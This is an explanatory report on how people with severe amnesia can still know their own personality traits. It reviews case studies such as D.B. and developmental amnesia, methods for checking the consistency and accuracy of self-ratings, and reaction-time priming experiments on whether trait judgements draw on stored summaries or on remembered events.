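# Knowing one's own personality without remembering one's past: evidence from amnesia

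## The question and the kinds of memory behind it

Some people with severe amnesia cannot recall a single event from their own lives but can still describe their personalities. Their relatives, describing them separately, largely agree. These cases interest psychologists and philosophers because they bear on how anyone comes to know their own traits, such as stubbornness, shyness or kindness, and what that knowledge depends on afterwards.

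Suppose a psychologist asks an elderly man with amnesia to describe one occasion when he did something kind. Even with time and prompting, he cannot recall one from his childhood or from last week. Then, using a questionnaire, she asks how considerate he is, and he answers "quite a bit." His daughter fills in the same questionnaire about him and gives the same answer.

The man in this example is hypothetical, but he resembles a real patient. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, described D.B., a 78-year-old man whose heart had stopped during a game of basketball. He could not recall a single event from any period of his life, yet his ratings of his own personality matched his daughter's ratings of him about as well as the self-ratings of two healthy people his age matched their children's ratings of them.

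D.B. could answer questions about his personality even though he could not remember his past. This is odd only if we assume that people know what they are like by remembering what they have done, but the assumption comes naturally. Nobody is born knowing that he is considerate, and the obvious evidence is his past behaviour, such as giving a neighbour a lift or remembering a birthday. Without those memories, he should not know what he is like. National Geographic's *The Unwritten Self* describes this assumption as a belief in an "internal Book of Life", which people must open before they can answer a question like "Am I a kind person?"

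That reasoning has a gap, because people may learn their traits from their behaviour without recalling the behaviour every time someone asks. Most adults know that Paris is the capital of France but could not say when they learned it. Perhaps "I am considerate" is similar, a conclusion people keep after forgetting the evidence for it. Psychologists call this the abstraction view. This report calls it the summary account, since it holds that people consult a stored generalisation. On the rival exemplar account, people retrieve past behaviour and work out the answer from it. The two accounts are very hard to tell apart in healthy people. As Klein and colleagues point out, a healthy person has both the generalisation and the memories behind it, so no experimenter can be certain that the memories played no part in the judgement. Severe amnesia can help separate the accounts because it prevents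 people from retrieving those memories.

### Remembering and knowing

The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of memory, which the Toronto psychologist Endel Tulving introduced in 1972 and kept revising for decades. Renoult and Rugg trace the changes in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*. Tulving first described episodic memory as memory for "personally experienced unique events". One of his examples was meeting, on a summer holiday, a retired sea captain who knew more jokes than anyone else he had ever met. He first described semantic memory as "a mental thesaurus" of the words, meanings and rules a person needs to use language. By 1983 he had widened it to general knowledge of the world, including knowledge that is hard to put into words.

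Semantic memory, as originally defined, holds no record of how a person learned its contents. So if trait knowledge is semantic, a person should be able to have it without being able to say where it came from.

Tulving also came to see the experience of remembering as central to episodic memory. *Episodic Memory* (Tulving, 2002) still ties this kind of memory to the what, where and when of an event, but adds that the person must relive the event as part of his or her own past. Tulving calls this mental time travel, and the awareness that goes with it "autonoetic", or self-knowing. Semantic memory brings only the awareness of knowing that something is so. For example, a woman whose parents told her that she broke her arm at the age of three knows that it happened, but she may not remember it.

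Episodic memory here means memory of particular events one lived through, recalled as having happened to oneself at a time and place. Semantic memory is general knowledge held without recalling when or how one learned it. A true statement about one's own past can come from either, so a patient's correct answer does not by itself show that he has episodic memory. Tulving held more generally that few if any memory tests draw on one system alone.

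The knowledge that "I am considerate" concerns one particular person, as an episodic memory does, but it has no date or place. Researchers call this personal semantic memory, meaning knowledge about oneself that is not memory of a particular event. *The shared and unique neural correlates of personal semantic, general semantic* (Tanguay, Palombo and colleagues, 2023) uses yoga to illustrate all three kinds of memory. Knowing that yoga is a relaxing form of exercise is semantic. Remembering arriving late to class this weekend and annoying the teacher is episodic. Knowing that one is adept at yoga, or knowing one's usual routine at the gym, is personal semantic.

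The category does not quite fit Tulving's scheme. As Renoult and Rugg observe, in 1983 he described semantic memory as shared across a culture and independent of a person's identity, and a person's opinion of his own stubbornness is neither. Other theorists doubt that there is a sharp line between episodic and semantic memory. *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* describes a family of theories that treat the two as opposite ends of one scale, with generalities about one's life drawn from many specific instances. The exact position of the line makes little difference for a patient who can recall no events, but it matters more when interpreting the case, because trait knowledge might survive without belonging to the same memory system as knowledge of facts like the capital of France.

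### What amnesia takes and what it leaves

Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories formed before an injury or illness, and anterograde amnesia is the inability to form new lasting memories after it. According to *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* (Allen, 2018), most patients have some of both, and patients with a severe form of one tend to have a severe form of the other. Retrograde amnesia is usually worst for the period just before the injury and spares older memories, so a case like D.B.'s, in which nothing comes back, is extreme.

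Allen lists causes of amnesia including head injury, brain surgery for epilepsy, lack of oxygen, viral infection of the brain and Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder associated with alcoholism. The damage is most often in the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe, especially the hippocampus.

Patients with amnesia generally speak and move normally. Many can repeat a string of digits immediately, but may forget it after half a minute of distraction. They can learn new skills, and they may keep much of the factual knowledge they had before the injury, though researchers disagree about whether they can add to it. Many also have trouble imagining a coherent scene. This could affect how they answer questions about their own character, since one way to answer is to imagine how they would behave.

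Retrograde amnesia removes memories of past behaviour from which a person might have worked out his traits, and anterograde amnesia stops him from forming new ones. Studying a patient with anterograde amnesia alone proves little about self-knowledge, because he can still draw on decades of remembered behaviour. Similarly, a patient who has lost only the past year can draw on earlier years. The most useful evidence comes from the few people with near-total loss in both directions.

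Even these cases have a weakness, because someone injured at 30 or 78 could remember events until that day and could have drawn every conclusion about his character before he lost those memories. Developmental amnesia results from damage in infancy or childhood, and it largely rules out that explanation when the damage comes early enough. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, describe the typical history, in which a newborn suffers a lack of oxygen that damages the hippocampus on both sides, recovers, and learns to walk and talk on schedule. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* describes how parents later notice that the child has no memory of a birthday party and cannot say what happened that day.

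These children nonetheless learn to read, develop a normal vocabulary and know a great deal about the world. It is debatable how normal their learning is. Pauly‐Takacs and Moulin (2025) note in *Slowly learned but not forgotten* that in the laboratory these children learn new facts slowly and need more repetition than other children, but then retain them well. The label originally applied only to damage that was confined to the hippocampus and occurred around birth or in the first year of life. It has since broadened, as researchers found much the same pattern after injuries in middle childhood and early adolescence, and after more widespread damage from brain tumours. A person injured at 11 has had some years of ordinary remembering, so the age of injury needs checking in each case.

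The best-known person with the condition, whom researchers call Jon, normally takes the lift up from the underground station when he visits a London laboratory. One day the lift was out of order and he climbed the 171 steps. On arrival he said that he had taken the lift, and when the researchers asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" Elward and Vargha-Khadem ask how a man who does not remember his journeys can have learned what he typically does on them. Evidently a person can form an accurate generalisation about himself without lasting memories of the occasions behind it, and may then rely on it even on a day when it does not apply.

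### What counts as a trait

Psychologists commonly use the word "trait" to mean a relatively stable regularity in how a person behaves, feels and thinks. A sociable person, for example, tends to seek out company across many occasions and over years, even if she is not enjoying a particular party. A habit such as taking the lift is hardly a matter of character.

A mood is a condition of the moment or the day, and a normally cheerful man can be in a foul one. Personality also varies from moment to moment. *Do People Know What They’re Like in the Moment?* separates knowing what one is like in general, which it calls trait self-knowledge, from knowing how one's personality is fluctuating right now. The difference is important for amnesia research because a patient can report his present mood without memory, simply by attending to how he feels. His answer to a question about a trait is interesting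 because it concerns more than the present.

Values are different again. A value is something a person thinks important, and people fall short of their values all the time: a man may prize generosity and rarely pay for lunch. He can discover what he values by considering what seems worthwhile to him now, but whether he is generous depends on how he generally acts. (Questionnaires cannot entirely stop people from answering the easier question.)

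Biographical facts, such as the name of one's school or the number of one's children, reach beyond the present and belong with traits in personal semantic memory. But Klein and Gangi (2010), in *The multiplicity of self*, list them as a separate kind of self-knowledge, and there are good reasons to do so. Documents can confirm a date of birth but not whether someone is stubborn. Stubbornness is a matter of degree, so researchers ask about it on a scale running from something like "not at all" to "definitely". They usually check the patient's answers against ratings from an informant, who is a relative or carer. A biographical fact can also come from a single source, such as a parent's remark, while a trait sums up many events, none of which is essential to it. Someone who forgets one act of kindness should therefore still know that he is kind. More surprisingly, he may still know it after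 forgetting all of them.

### What the evidence has to settle

D.B.'s agreement with his daughter leaves most of the interesting questions open, including what knowledge of his character, if any, he has stored. Klein and colleagues warn that if people can judge their traits without recalling events, it does not follow that they use semantic memory instead. A patient might consult a stored generalisation. He might instead imagine how he would act now and infer his traits from that, which would not require a stored description of his character. Past events might also still influence him without his awareness. Klein and Gangi reply to this last suggestion that episodic memory is conscious by definition, so an unconscious influence would not be episodic. This is a fair point about the term, but it does not rule out the influence, and they accept that experiments have to address the possibility.

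A patient's ratings of his own personality can be reliable without being accurate. They are reliable if he gives the same answers a week later. Accuracy is harder to establish because it requires agreement with an outside standard. A patient who claims every flattering quality will answer consistently, and his ratings may even match those given by a daughter who is fond of him.

Even if a patient's ratings of his own personality are accurate, they may rest on old knowledge. Brain injury and dementia sometimes change people's personalities. If an easy-going man becomes irritable but still describes himself as easy-going, he is relying on knowledge he formed before the damage. If he describes himself as irritable, he has updated his self-knowledge without remembering any of the outbursts that would have shown him the change. Such updating may be difficult. Elward and Vargha-Khadem judge that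 people who become amnesic as adults are worse at learning new facts than people injured in infancy, though they note that nobody had compared the two groups directly on the same tests.

If trait self-knowledge survives severe damage to the hippocampus, something else must support it. The natural candidate is the medial prefrontal cortex, the inner surface of the front of the brain, which Tanguay and colleagues link to self-reflection. Scans can show that a region is active while people judge themselves, but to learn whether people need it to do so, researchers have to study patients with damage to that region.

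The last question is as much philosophical as psychological. A daughter can know that her father is considerate. If he says the same of himself but cannot remember a single instance, does he know it in a way she does not, or does he only have a correct description of a man who happens to be him? Renoult and Rugg report that Tulving thought recollection has a feeling close to what William James called "warmth and intimacy", and that semantic knowledge lacks it. On that view, D.B.'s knowledge of his character might have little of that warmth. But Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, separates what a person knows about himself from the self that does the knowing, and holds that people grasp the second by feeling rather than by evidence. If that is right, a man could lose every scene from his past and still feel that the considerate person described on the questionnaire is him.

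## How self-ratings are tested for consistency and accuracy

To test D.B., Klein and colleagues took 60 trait adjectives of about average familiarity from published lists, some flattering and some not. D.B. rated how well each word described him by circling "not at all", "somewhat", "quite a bit" or "definitely", and he rated all 60 again a week later. His daughter rated him on the same questionnaire. Tulving had earlier done much the same with K.C., a man who, after a motorcycle accident, could not recall anything he had ever done. In that study, K.C.'s mother rated him.

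Comparing D.B.'s ratings across the two sessions tests their reliability, and comparing them with his daughter's tests their accuracy. Severe anterograde amnesia makes the retest more convincing because a patient who has forgotten the first session cannot circle the same answers from memory, as a healthy person might when shown the same words a week later.

### Consistent and wrong

In this invented example, a father rates himself on six traits, from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("definitely"), and does so again a week later. His daughter then rates him, and we assume her ratings are accurate.

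| Trait | Father, first session | Father, a week later | Daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Anxious | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Talkative | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Tidy | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Patient | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Generous | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It ranges from 1, when they rise and fall together perfectly, through 0, when they are unrelated, to −1, when one rises exactly as the other falls. Calculating it involves subtracting each column's average from its ratings, multiplying the paired differences for each trait and adding up the products. That total is then divided by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared differences. Every column in this table averages 2.5 and has squared differences that add up to 9.5, so the divisor is always 9.5.

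For the father's two sessions, the four traits on which he repeated his answer add 2.25 each, and talkative and tidy subtract 0.25 each. The total is 8.5, which divided by 9.5 gives a correlation of .89. For the father's first session and his daughter's ratings, anxious and generous add 2.25 each, stubborn and patient subtract 2.25 each, and talkative and tidy again subtract 0.25 each. The total is −0.5, which gives a correlation of −.05.

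So the father's ratings are very consistent but bear no relation to what he is like. He thinks he is patient and not at all stubborn, and he will still think so next week. A milder mismatch can occur in real patients, such as K.R., who had Alzheimer's disease and gave reliable ratings that were out of date. Ratings cannot be accurate but inconsistent, because a man who answers at random will match neither his own ratings a week later nor his daughter's ratings of him.

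### Percentages and correlations

Some researchers report the percentage of ratings that match instead of a correlation. K.C.'s ratings matched across his two sessions 78% of the time and matched his mother's 73% of the time. Percentages and correlations are on different scales, so the 73% does not show that K.C. knew himself better than D.B., whose ratings had a correlation of .64 with his daughter's.

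The invented father and daughter gave identical ratings on two traits out of six, or 33%, even though their correlation is about zero. Each rated a third of the words 1, a third 4, a sixth 2 and a sixth 3. Two people who assigned ratings at random in those proportions would match on 28% of the words. Chance matches are more common when there are fewer possible answers. If two people go through a yes-or-no list and each says yes to 70% of the words at random, they will match 58% of the time. A percentage therefore means little without a chance baseline, and Klein and colleagues report K.C.'s percentages without one.

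The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). For the invented pair it is .08. Kappa can be much lower than the raw agreement. In *The use of the EQ-5D as a measure*, 478 people with dementia and their carers separately rated the patient's health. Their ratings matched 63% of the time on self-care and 58% on pain, but kappa was .25 for both. On everyday activities they matched 39% of the time, and kappa was only .09.

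Correlations have a weakness too, because they ignore differences in level. If a daughter rated her father exactly one point lower than he rated himself on every trait, their ratings would never match but would correlate perfectly. Among the 272 pairs in *Patient and caregiver perspectives on quality of life in dementia*, patients' and carers' ratings of the patient's quality of life correlated at .39, even though the patients' average was nine points higher. No formula converts percentage agreement into a correlation, because the two measure different things.

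### Flattering and ordinary profiles

Even a high correlation might not reflect anything particular to the patient. Most people describe themselves as hard-working and few as lazy. Participants in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* rated themselves 5.71 on average for "hard working" and 2.59 for "lazy", and judged the first trait far more desirable. Their ratings of the average person showed a weaker version of the same pattern. If a patient and his fond daughter both follow this pattern when rating him, their ratings will agree whatever he is like.

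Borkenau and Leising (2016), in *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, give the example of an imaginary man called Tim, who scores 5 for lazy, 7 for self-assured and 7 for friendly on a scale from 0 to 9. The average person scores 3, 6 and 8. If a stranger who has never met Tim wrote down the average person's scores, they would correlate with Tim's at .92. Three traits are too few to prove anything, but the problem remains with more. Borkenau and Leising recommend subtracting the average profile before comparing ratings. This leaves Tim with +2, +1 and −1, meaning he is lazier, more self-assured and less friendly than the average person. The stranger's scores all become zero because they contain no information specific to Tim.

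Subtracting the average profile can remove much of the agreement between real people's self-ratings and other people's ratings of them. In *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others*, Ibrahim, Brill and colleagues (2023) asked 155 people, their mothers and their friends to complete a questionnaire on feeling like a fraud despite one's successes. After the subtraction, agreement with mothers fell from .47 to .29 and agreement with friends from .41 to .23. The questionnaire covers a narrow range of feelings, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a general list of traits.

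Subtracting the average profile requires ratings from many people on the same words, which someone studying a single patient may not have. Klein and colleagues instead correlated D.B.'s self-ratings with the ratings that the two healthy participants' children gave their own parents. If D.B. had merely described a nice old man, his self-ratings should have matched those children's ratings about as well as they matched his daughter's ratings of him. The average correlation was .30, less than half the .64 between D.B. and his daughter. The .30 is a rough estimate of how much agreement comes from describing anybody favourably.

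This control is good but small, since it rests on two other families. It also cannot show how a father and daughter came to share their view of him. Perhaps the family has always called him stubborn, and both of them are repeating it. Their agreement would still be specific to him, so it would pass the test, but the daughter's rating would not be independent evidence that he is stubborn.

### Sixty words and one man

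D.B.'s correlation would have been somewhat different with a different set of 60 words, and a confidence interval gives a range for that uncertainty. The standard method, Fisher's, first converts the correlation *r* into z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], because the spread of z hardly depends on the size of the true correlation. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of paired ratings. For a correlation of .64 and 60 words, z is 0.76 and its standard error is 0.13. The range within 1.96 standard errors of z is 0.50 to 1.02, which converts back to a 95% interval of about .46 to .77 for the correlation.

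The same calculation for the control correlation of .30 gives a range of roughly .05 to .51. The two ranges overlap slightly, so the difference between D.B.'s daughter and the other children is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain. With only six words, the interval around the invented father's −.05 runs from −.83 to .79, which is too wide to be useful.

In most psychological research, n is the number of people, and the interval indicates what to expect from other people of the same sort. In a single case, n is the number of words, so the interval of .46 to .77 indicates how closely D.B. and his daughter might have agreed on other trait words. A questionnaire with 600 words would narrow the interval greatly, but it still wouldn't show what to expect from other patients with amnesia.

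The calculated interval is probably too narrow even for that. The formula assumes that each word supplies separate information, but trait words overlap. A man who calls himself kind will probably call himself considerate and helpful too. If 60 words carried only as much information as 20 unrelated ones, the interval would widen to about .28 to .84. Nobody knows how many unrelated words D.B.'s list is equivalent to, so it seems best to treat the calculated interval as the minimum width.

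### What an informant can know

All of this treats the daughter's ratings as the standard, but they are one person's opinions. She can see whether her father talks a lot at dinner, but not whether he worries at night unless he tells her. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled studies of more than 44,000 people and found this pattern across the "Big Five", the five broad traits that most personality research uses. People agreed most with others about extraversion, which is easy to observe, less about emotional stability and openness to experience, and least about agreeableness, perhaps because whether someone is agreeable depends partly on who is judging.

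Informants also see people in particular roles. Spouses' ratings of extraversion correlated with self-ratings at .50, but parents' ratings correlated at only .36, even though parents have usually known the person longest. Connelly and Ones suggest that parents seldom see their children among friends, and that some may still be describing the child they remember. Their breakdown of relatives lists spouses, parents and siblings, with no separate category for adult children. Adult children were the informants for D.B. and the healthy participants tested alongside him. A grown daughter has presumably seen more of her father as a parent than at work.

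Borkenau and Leising report that informants who like a person describe him more favourably and as more like everybody else. Informants who know him well, by contrast, agree more about what sets him apart. But people tend to like those they know well, so a devoted daughter may be the best informed rater available and still give one of the most flattering descriptions.

Two people's ratings of the same third person usually correlate at only .30 to .45, according to Connelly and Ones, and *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample* reports correlations of .29 to .35 for the Big Five. Connelly and Ones calculate that researchers would need to average the ratings of five informants to reach a reliability of .80 in the best case, and ten in a more typical one. D.B. and K.C. each had only one informant. A low correlation between a patient's ratings and his informant's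 could therefore mean that he does not know himself, that the informant does not know him, or both. A high correlation is more informative, because independent errors by the two raters would lower it.

### Healthy adults and memory-clinic patients

In the studies that Connelly and Ones pooled, healthy people's self-ratings correlated with a family member's ratings at .37 to .48, depending on the trait, and with a stranger's at .08 to .22. Ashton and Lee (2025), in *Self- and Observer Reports of Personality*, likewise conclude that self-ratings agree rather well with those of close acquaintances, though somewhat less well on traits related to cooperation.

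D.B.'s .64 is higher than Connelly and Ones's figures, but it also shouldn't be compared with them because it measures a different kind of agreement. Their figures show, for one trait at a time, whether people who rate themselves higher than others do are also rated higher by their relatives. D.B.'s figure shows whether the traits he rates highest in himself are the ones his daughter rates highest in him. In *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015) compared the two kinds of correlation using ratings from 4,115 people and their informants. The averages of the two become identical only after the ratings are standardised, which removes the average profile along with differences in how high and how widely each person rates. D.B.'s .64 still includes the average profile. The fair comparison is with the healthy parents who filled in the same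 questionnaire, and they did about as well as he did.

Healthy people also don't generally rate themselves more favorably than their informants do. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 33,033 people, found almost no difference between the average self-rating and the average informant rating. This does not settle the problem of generic profiles, since both raters may give equally favorable ratings.

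For people with failing memory the best direct comparison here is a small one. Tolea and Galvin (2020), in *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status*, compared ratings from 79 consecutive pairs of patients and carers at their centre. The patients' average age was 77. Just over half had dementia, 41% had mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia), and the rest were cognitively normal. Tolea and Galvin used the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters on which 1 is perfect:

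| Trait | Agreement | 95% interval | Carers' ratings compared with patients' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .49 | .30 to .64 | lower |
| Neuroticism | .44 | .25 to .61 | higher |
| Openness | .43 | .24 to .60 | lower |
| Extraversion | .40 | .19 to .57 | higher |

These figures are fairly close to those for healthy people and their families, which is surprising because most of the group had dementia. The intervals are wide, however, and this time they are calculated across people (n = 79 pairs). Tolea and Galvin also report that agreement was worse in dementia than in mild impairment, but they published figures for different traits in the two groups, so it is hard to tell how much worse. For agreeableness in dementia, agreement was .34, with an interval from .03 to .59, so the true agreement could be close to zero.

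Disagreement in such pairs need not mean that the patient is mistaken. Tolea and Galvin point out that when researchers ask about a patient's lifelong personality, informants often describe him as he was before the disease began, while the patient may describe himself as he is now. A daughter might say that her father is easy-going while he says that he is irritable, and both could be right. Researchers can avoid this confusion by asking her to rate him twice, once as he was before the disease and once as he is now. The first rating still depends on her memory. After several years of looking after an irritable man, she may remember him as more irritable than he was before the disease, or, because she misses the man he used to be, she may remember him too favourably.

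## Reaction-time experiments on how people judge their own traits

People might judge their own traits by consulting a stored generalisation, as the summary account holds, or by working out the answer from remembered behaviour, as the exemplar account holds. Even consistent and accurate self-ratings may not show which method a person used. From the late 1980s, the psychologists Stanley Klein and Judith Loftus tried to find out by timing healthy students as they judged their own traits.

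### Four events and an average

Sherman and Klein (1994), in *Development and Representation of Personality Impressions*, distinguish the pure forms of these two accounts from mixed accounts, in which people can use either method. They were writing about how we judge other people, but the same options apply to how we judge ourselves.

Suppose a woman has done four things that bear on whether she is kind. The table gives each a score from 0 to 10 for how kind it was and a weight from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles what the word "kind" brings to mind.

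| Event | Kindness | Similarity weight | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lent a neighbour a ladder | 6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Sat with a sick friend | 9 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Walked past a lost tourist | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Drove a colleague to hospital | 10 | 1 | 7 |

If the exemplar account is right, she calculates nothing until someone asks her whether she is kind. She then retrieves the four events from memory, and her answer is the average of their scores, weighted by similarity. The scores multiplied by their weights add up to 23.5 (3 + 9 + 1.5 + 10), and dividing by the sum of the weights (3) gives about 7.8.

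If the summary account is right, she updates the average after each event. The new average equals the old one plus (new score − old average) / n, where n is the number of events so far. She needs to keep only the old average and the count, so she could forget each event once she had updated the average. After the fourth event, the average is 7.

She would circle "quite a bit" with either number. The numbers differ because of the weights, but a running average could also be weighted, so a researcher could not tell from her answer which method she used.

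If she loses all four memories, then on the exemplar account she has nothing left to average and cannot answer, but on the summary account she still has her 7. If she then snaps at a nurse, an act that scores 2, the average drops to 7 + (2 − 7)/5 = 6 and stays there even if she has forgotten the incident by evening. A plain average changes less with each new event, so after a thousand events the same outburst would lower it by only 0.005. To track a real change in personality, the summary would have to give more weight to recent behaviour, for example by moving a tenth of the way towards each new score.

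### The priming method

Klein and Loftus relied on priming, which occurs when doing one task speeds up another that needs the same information. Klein, Babey and Sherman (1997), in *The functional independence of trait and behavioral self-knowledge*, describe the procedure. A student sits at a computer and sees a cue, and a second later a trait word such as "kind" appears below it. The cue tells her which of three things to do:

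- describe: decide whether the word describes her
- recall: bring to mind a specific occasion when she behaved that way
- define: think of what the word means

She presses a key when she has finished. After a one-second pause, a new cue appears with the same word, and a timer runs until she presses the key again.

The crucial trials end with the recall task. If a participant decides whether she is kind by retrieving kind acts, those acts should still be active in her memory when the recall cue appears, and she should find one sooner than if she had just defined the word. If she consults a summary instead, deciding whether the word describes her should speed up recall no more than defining it does. Defining serves as the control because it also makes her read the word and think about its meaning. If judgements depend on remembered acts, recalling one first should also speed up the judgement.

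Students answered in their heads, so in most of these experiments only a key press shows that they recalled anything specific.

In one of the 1997 experiments, students judged a trait in roughly 2 to 2.6 seconds. Recalling an event usually takes them five seconds or more, so they are unlikely to have deliberately recalled one before each judgement. But the exemplar account does not require deliberate recall, since stored events might influence an answer without the person noticing. Priming should detect this influence too. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* (Klein, 2013) explains that the method assumes only that a judgement makes the memories it used easier to retrieve, whether or not they became conscious.

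### Judging oneself

In 1989 Klein, Loftus and Burton tested all nine pairings of the three tasks. Repeating a task made it faster, as expected. Describing oneself did not speed up recall any more than defining the word did.

That experiment analysed all traits together, which could have hidden differences between them. Several theorists had suggested that people hold summaries only of the traits central to their self-image and work out the rest from memory. So Klein, Loftus, Trafton and Fuhrman (1992) repeated the procedure with 90 trait words and afterwards had the participants rate how well each word described them. They then grouped the response times by whether the trait was high, medium or low in self-descriptiveness. Describing gave no advantage at any level. The pattern of times was the same when participants made their ratings two weeks beforehand, so the order of the tasks did not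 explain it.

By 2013 Klein had counted over a dozen studies with this outcome, apart from exceptions that the theory predicted. But each study found no difference, so its value as evidence depends on how small a difference it could have detected. In *Priming Exceptions*, Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2001) repeated the comparison with 18 students and 96 traits. The students took 6.3 seconds to recall a fitting event after describing themselves and 6.0 seconds after defining the word. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.4 seconds for that difference, so the 95% interval runs from a slowdown of 1.2 seconds to a speed-up of 0.5 seconds. The experiment therefore rules out a large speed-up but not one of half a second.

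### When people do use remembered events

Defenders of these results usually point out that the same method does detect priming under other conditions. In another of their 1992 experiments, Klein, Loftus, Trafton and Fuhrman had students judge whether traits described their mothers. Making this judgment sped up recall of something the mother had done when the trait described her moderately well, but not when it described her very well. The researchers proposed that students had seen their mothers display the highly descriptive traits often enough to form summaries of them, but had seen too little of the moderately descriptive traits to summarize those.

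Two further experiments in the same paper applied this idea to the self. Students judged what they were like in settings where they had a lot of experience of themselves and in settings where they had little, and only the second kind of judgement relied on remembered behaviour. The 1997 paper reports a similar experiment with 16 students in their first term, about two months after they arrived. They judged whether traits described them at college or before they came. Recalling a relevant event first, rather than just reading the word, saved them 0.79 seconds when they judged themselves at college and an unreliable 0.14 seconds when they judged themselves at home. (The average times in the paper's discussion imply 0.66 seconds for college, but either figure is much bigger than the one for home.)

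In these studies, the amount of experience depended on the setting or the person, and settings differ in other ways too. Sherman and Klein controlled it directly by inventing a man called Bob. Students read either two or eight moderately kind things he had done, such as letting another car into traffic, along with similar numbers of intelligent acts and some filler. Each student then did a single trial on "kind" or "intelligent", either judging Bob on the trait or defining the word before recalling a relevant act. They wrote down the act they had recalled, which makes this one of the better-checked experiments. The analysis covered 145 people. After reading two relevant acts, students took 4.5 seconds to recall one if they had judged Bob first and 6.2 seconds if they had defined the word. After eight acts, the times were 4.3 and 4.4 seconds, so recall was almost no faster after judging Bob.

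This is good evidence that people change methods as they learn more about someone, but weaker evidence that the purpose of a summary is to save time. Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2004), in *On the Acquisition of Knowledge About Personality Traits*, estimated that a summary saves five to six seconds on average. But students who knew only two of Bob's acts took about four seconds to judge him, and those who knew eight took 3.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

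Priming also shows only that a memory became active, not that the judgement depended on it. Sherman and Klein acknowledge that students may have had a shaky impression of Bob and looked for an example to support it. A later revision of the theory makes this more plausible. Klein, Sherman and Loftus (1996), in *The role of episodic and semantic memory*, found that even people with little experience of a trait in themselves have some general knowledge of it and can base a judgement on that knowledge.

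### Memories that contradict the trait

The results so far concern memories that fit the trait, but the 2001 experiments also tested memories that go against it. On half the trials the second word was the opposite of the first, so a student might decide whether she was polite and then have to recall an occasion when she was rude. The table shows how many seconds faster people were at recalling a memory after judging whether the first word described them than after defining it. A minus sign means they were slower after judging.

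| Person and trait judged | Recalling an act that fits the trait | Recalling an act that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself, very descriptive | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| Oneself, moderately descriptive | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Oneself, not descriptive | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Mother, very descriptive | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| Mother, moderately descriptive | 2.3 | −0.9 |

Students recalled events faster after judging whether a trait described them, but only events that contradicted the trait. The comparison task was defining the trait word, which might have created a false advantage for judging by slowing recall of contradicting events. In a follow-up with no first task, students took 6.4 seconds to recall a contradicting act, compared with 5.0 seconds when they had judged themselves first, so judging did speed up recall.

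Klein and Cosmides's group had predicted this. A summary such as "I am usually patient" is quick to use but doesn't show when it fails. A man deciding whether to teach his son to drive would benefit from also remembering the afternoon he shouted at the boy in a car park. The researchers' scope hypothesis is that retrieving a generalisation also brings up events that show its limits. Without a generalisation, there are no limits to show, which would explain why moderately descriptive traits in the mother results brought up fitting events and no contradicting ones.

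The third row of the table fits this explanation poorly. A student who said she was not at all rude was quicker to recall being polite after considering the word "rude". A polite act contradicts the word but is not an exception to her opinion of herself. The paper's answer is that occasions when the trait was absent limit any generalisation about it, even "rarely". That seems strained, because the useful exception to "I am rarely rude" is surely a time when she was rude.

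Whatever the explanation, the result narrows the earlier conclusion by showing that judging their own traits does activate healthy people's memories of events. The earlier experiments missed this because they tested only for memories of events that fit the trait. If the scope hypothesis is right, a patient who has lost his memory for events could still know what he is generally like but not remember the times he acted differently.

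### Keenan's objections

The psychologist J. M. Keenan stated her main objection in the title of a 1993 commentary, *An exemplar model can explain Klein and Loftus' results*. She also argued, as did another commentator, Brown, that the control task of defining a trait word may itself bring events to mind. Someone defining "kind" may well think of the time she looked after a neighbour's cat. If defining and describing both bring events to mind, recall will be equally fast after either, and the experiment will seem to show no priming even though both tasks primed recall.

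Klein, Babey and Sherman answered this by replacing the definition task with silent reading, which is much less likely to bring events to mind. With 19 students and the same 90 words, judging whether a word described them still gave no advantage over reading it, however well the word described them, and recalling an event did not speed up a later judgement. The college experiment supports the new control because reading helped the first-term students less than recalling did. If reading a word had activated memories as recalling does, it should have helped them as much.

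Keenan's other argument is harder to dismiss. When a question activates several memories, the activation may be divided among them, so that each gets less as their number grows (a fan effect). Two memories of Bob's kind acts would each get enough activation to speed up recall, but eight would each get too little. A person has thousands of memories of herself, so on this view she could consult them all every time she judged her own kindness and show no measurable priming. An exemplar account would then predict the absence of priming, which is the research programme's central result.

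Sherman and Klein tested this by making Bob's behaviour more striking. In their second experiment, students read about either one or six very kind acts, such as visiting a sick friend in hospital. Keenan's argument implies strong priming when there is only one act to activate. The 126 students in the analysis showed no reliable priming in either condition, apparently because one striking act was enough for them to form an impression. This shows that people can judge someone without recalling the single act they know about, but not quite that they do the same when judging themselves, where they have far more memories to draw on.

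The 2001 figures are more direct evidence about the self, although nobody designed them for this purpose. A woman who is not at all rude has few memories of being rude and many of being polite. Under a fan effect, each rude memory should therefore receive much more activation than each polite one. Yet when students judged traits that did not describe them, they were no quicker to recall acts that fitted the trait and 1.2 seconds quicker to recall acts that contradicted it. These averages are imprecise because each rests on only two traits per student, but they run opposite to what Keenan's account predicts.

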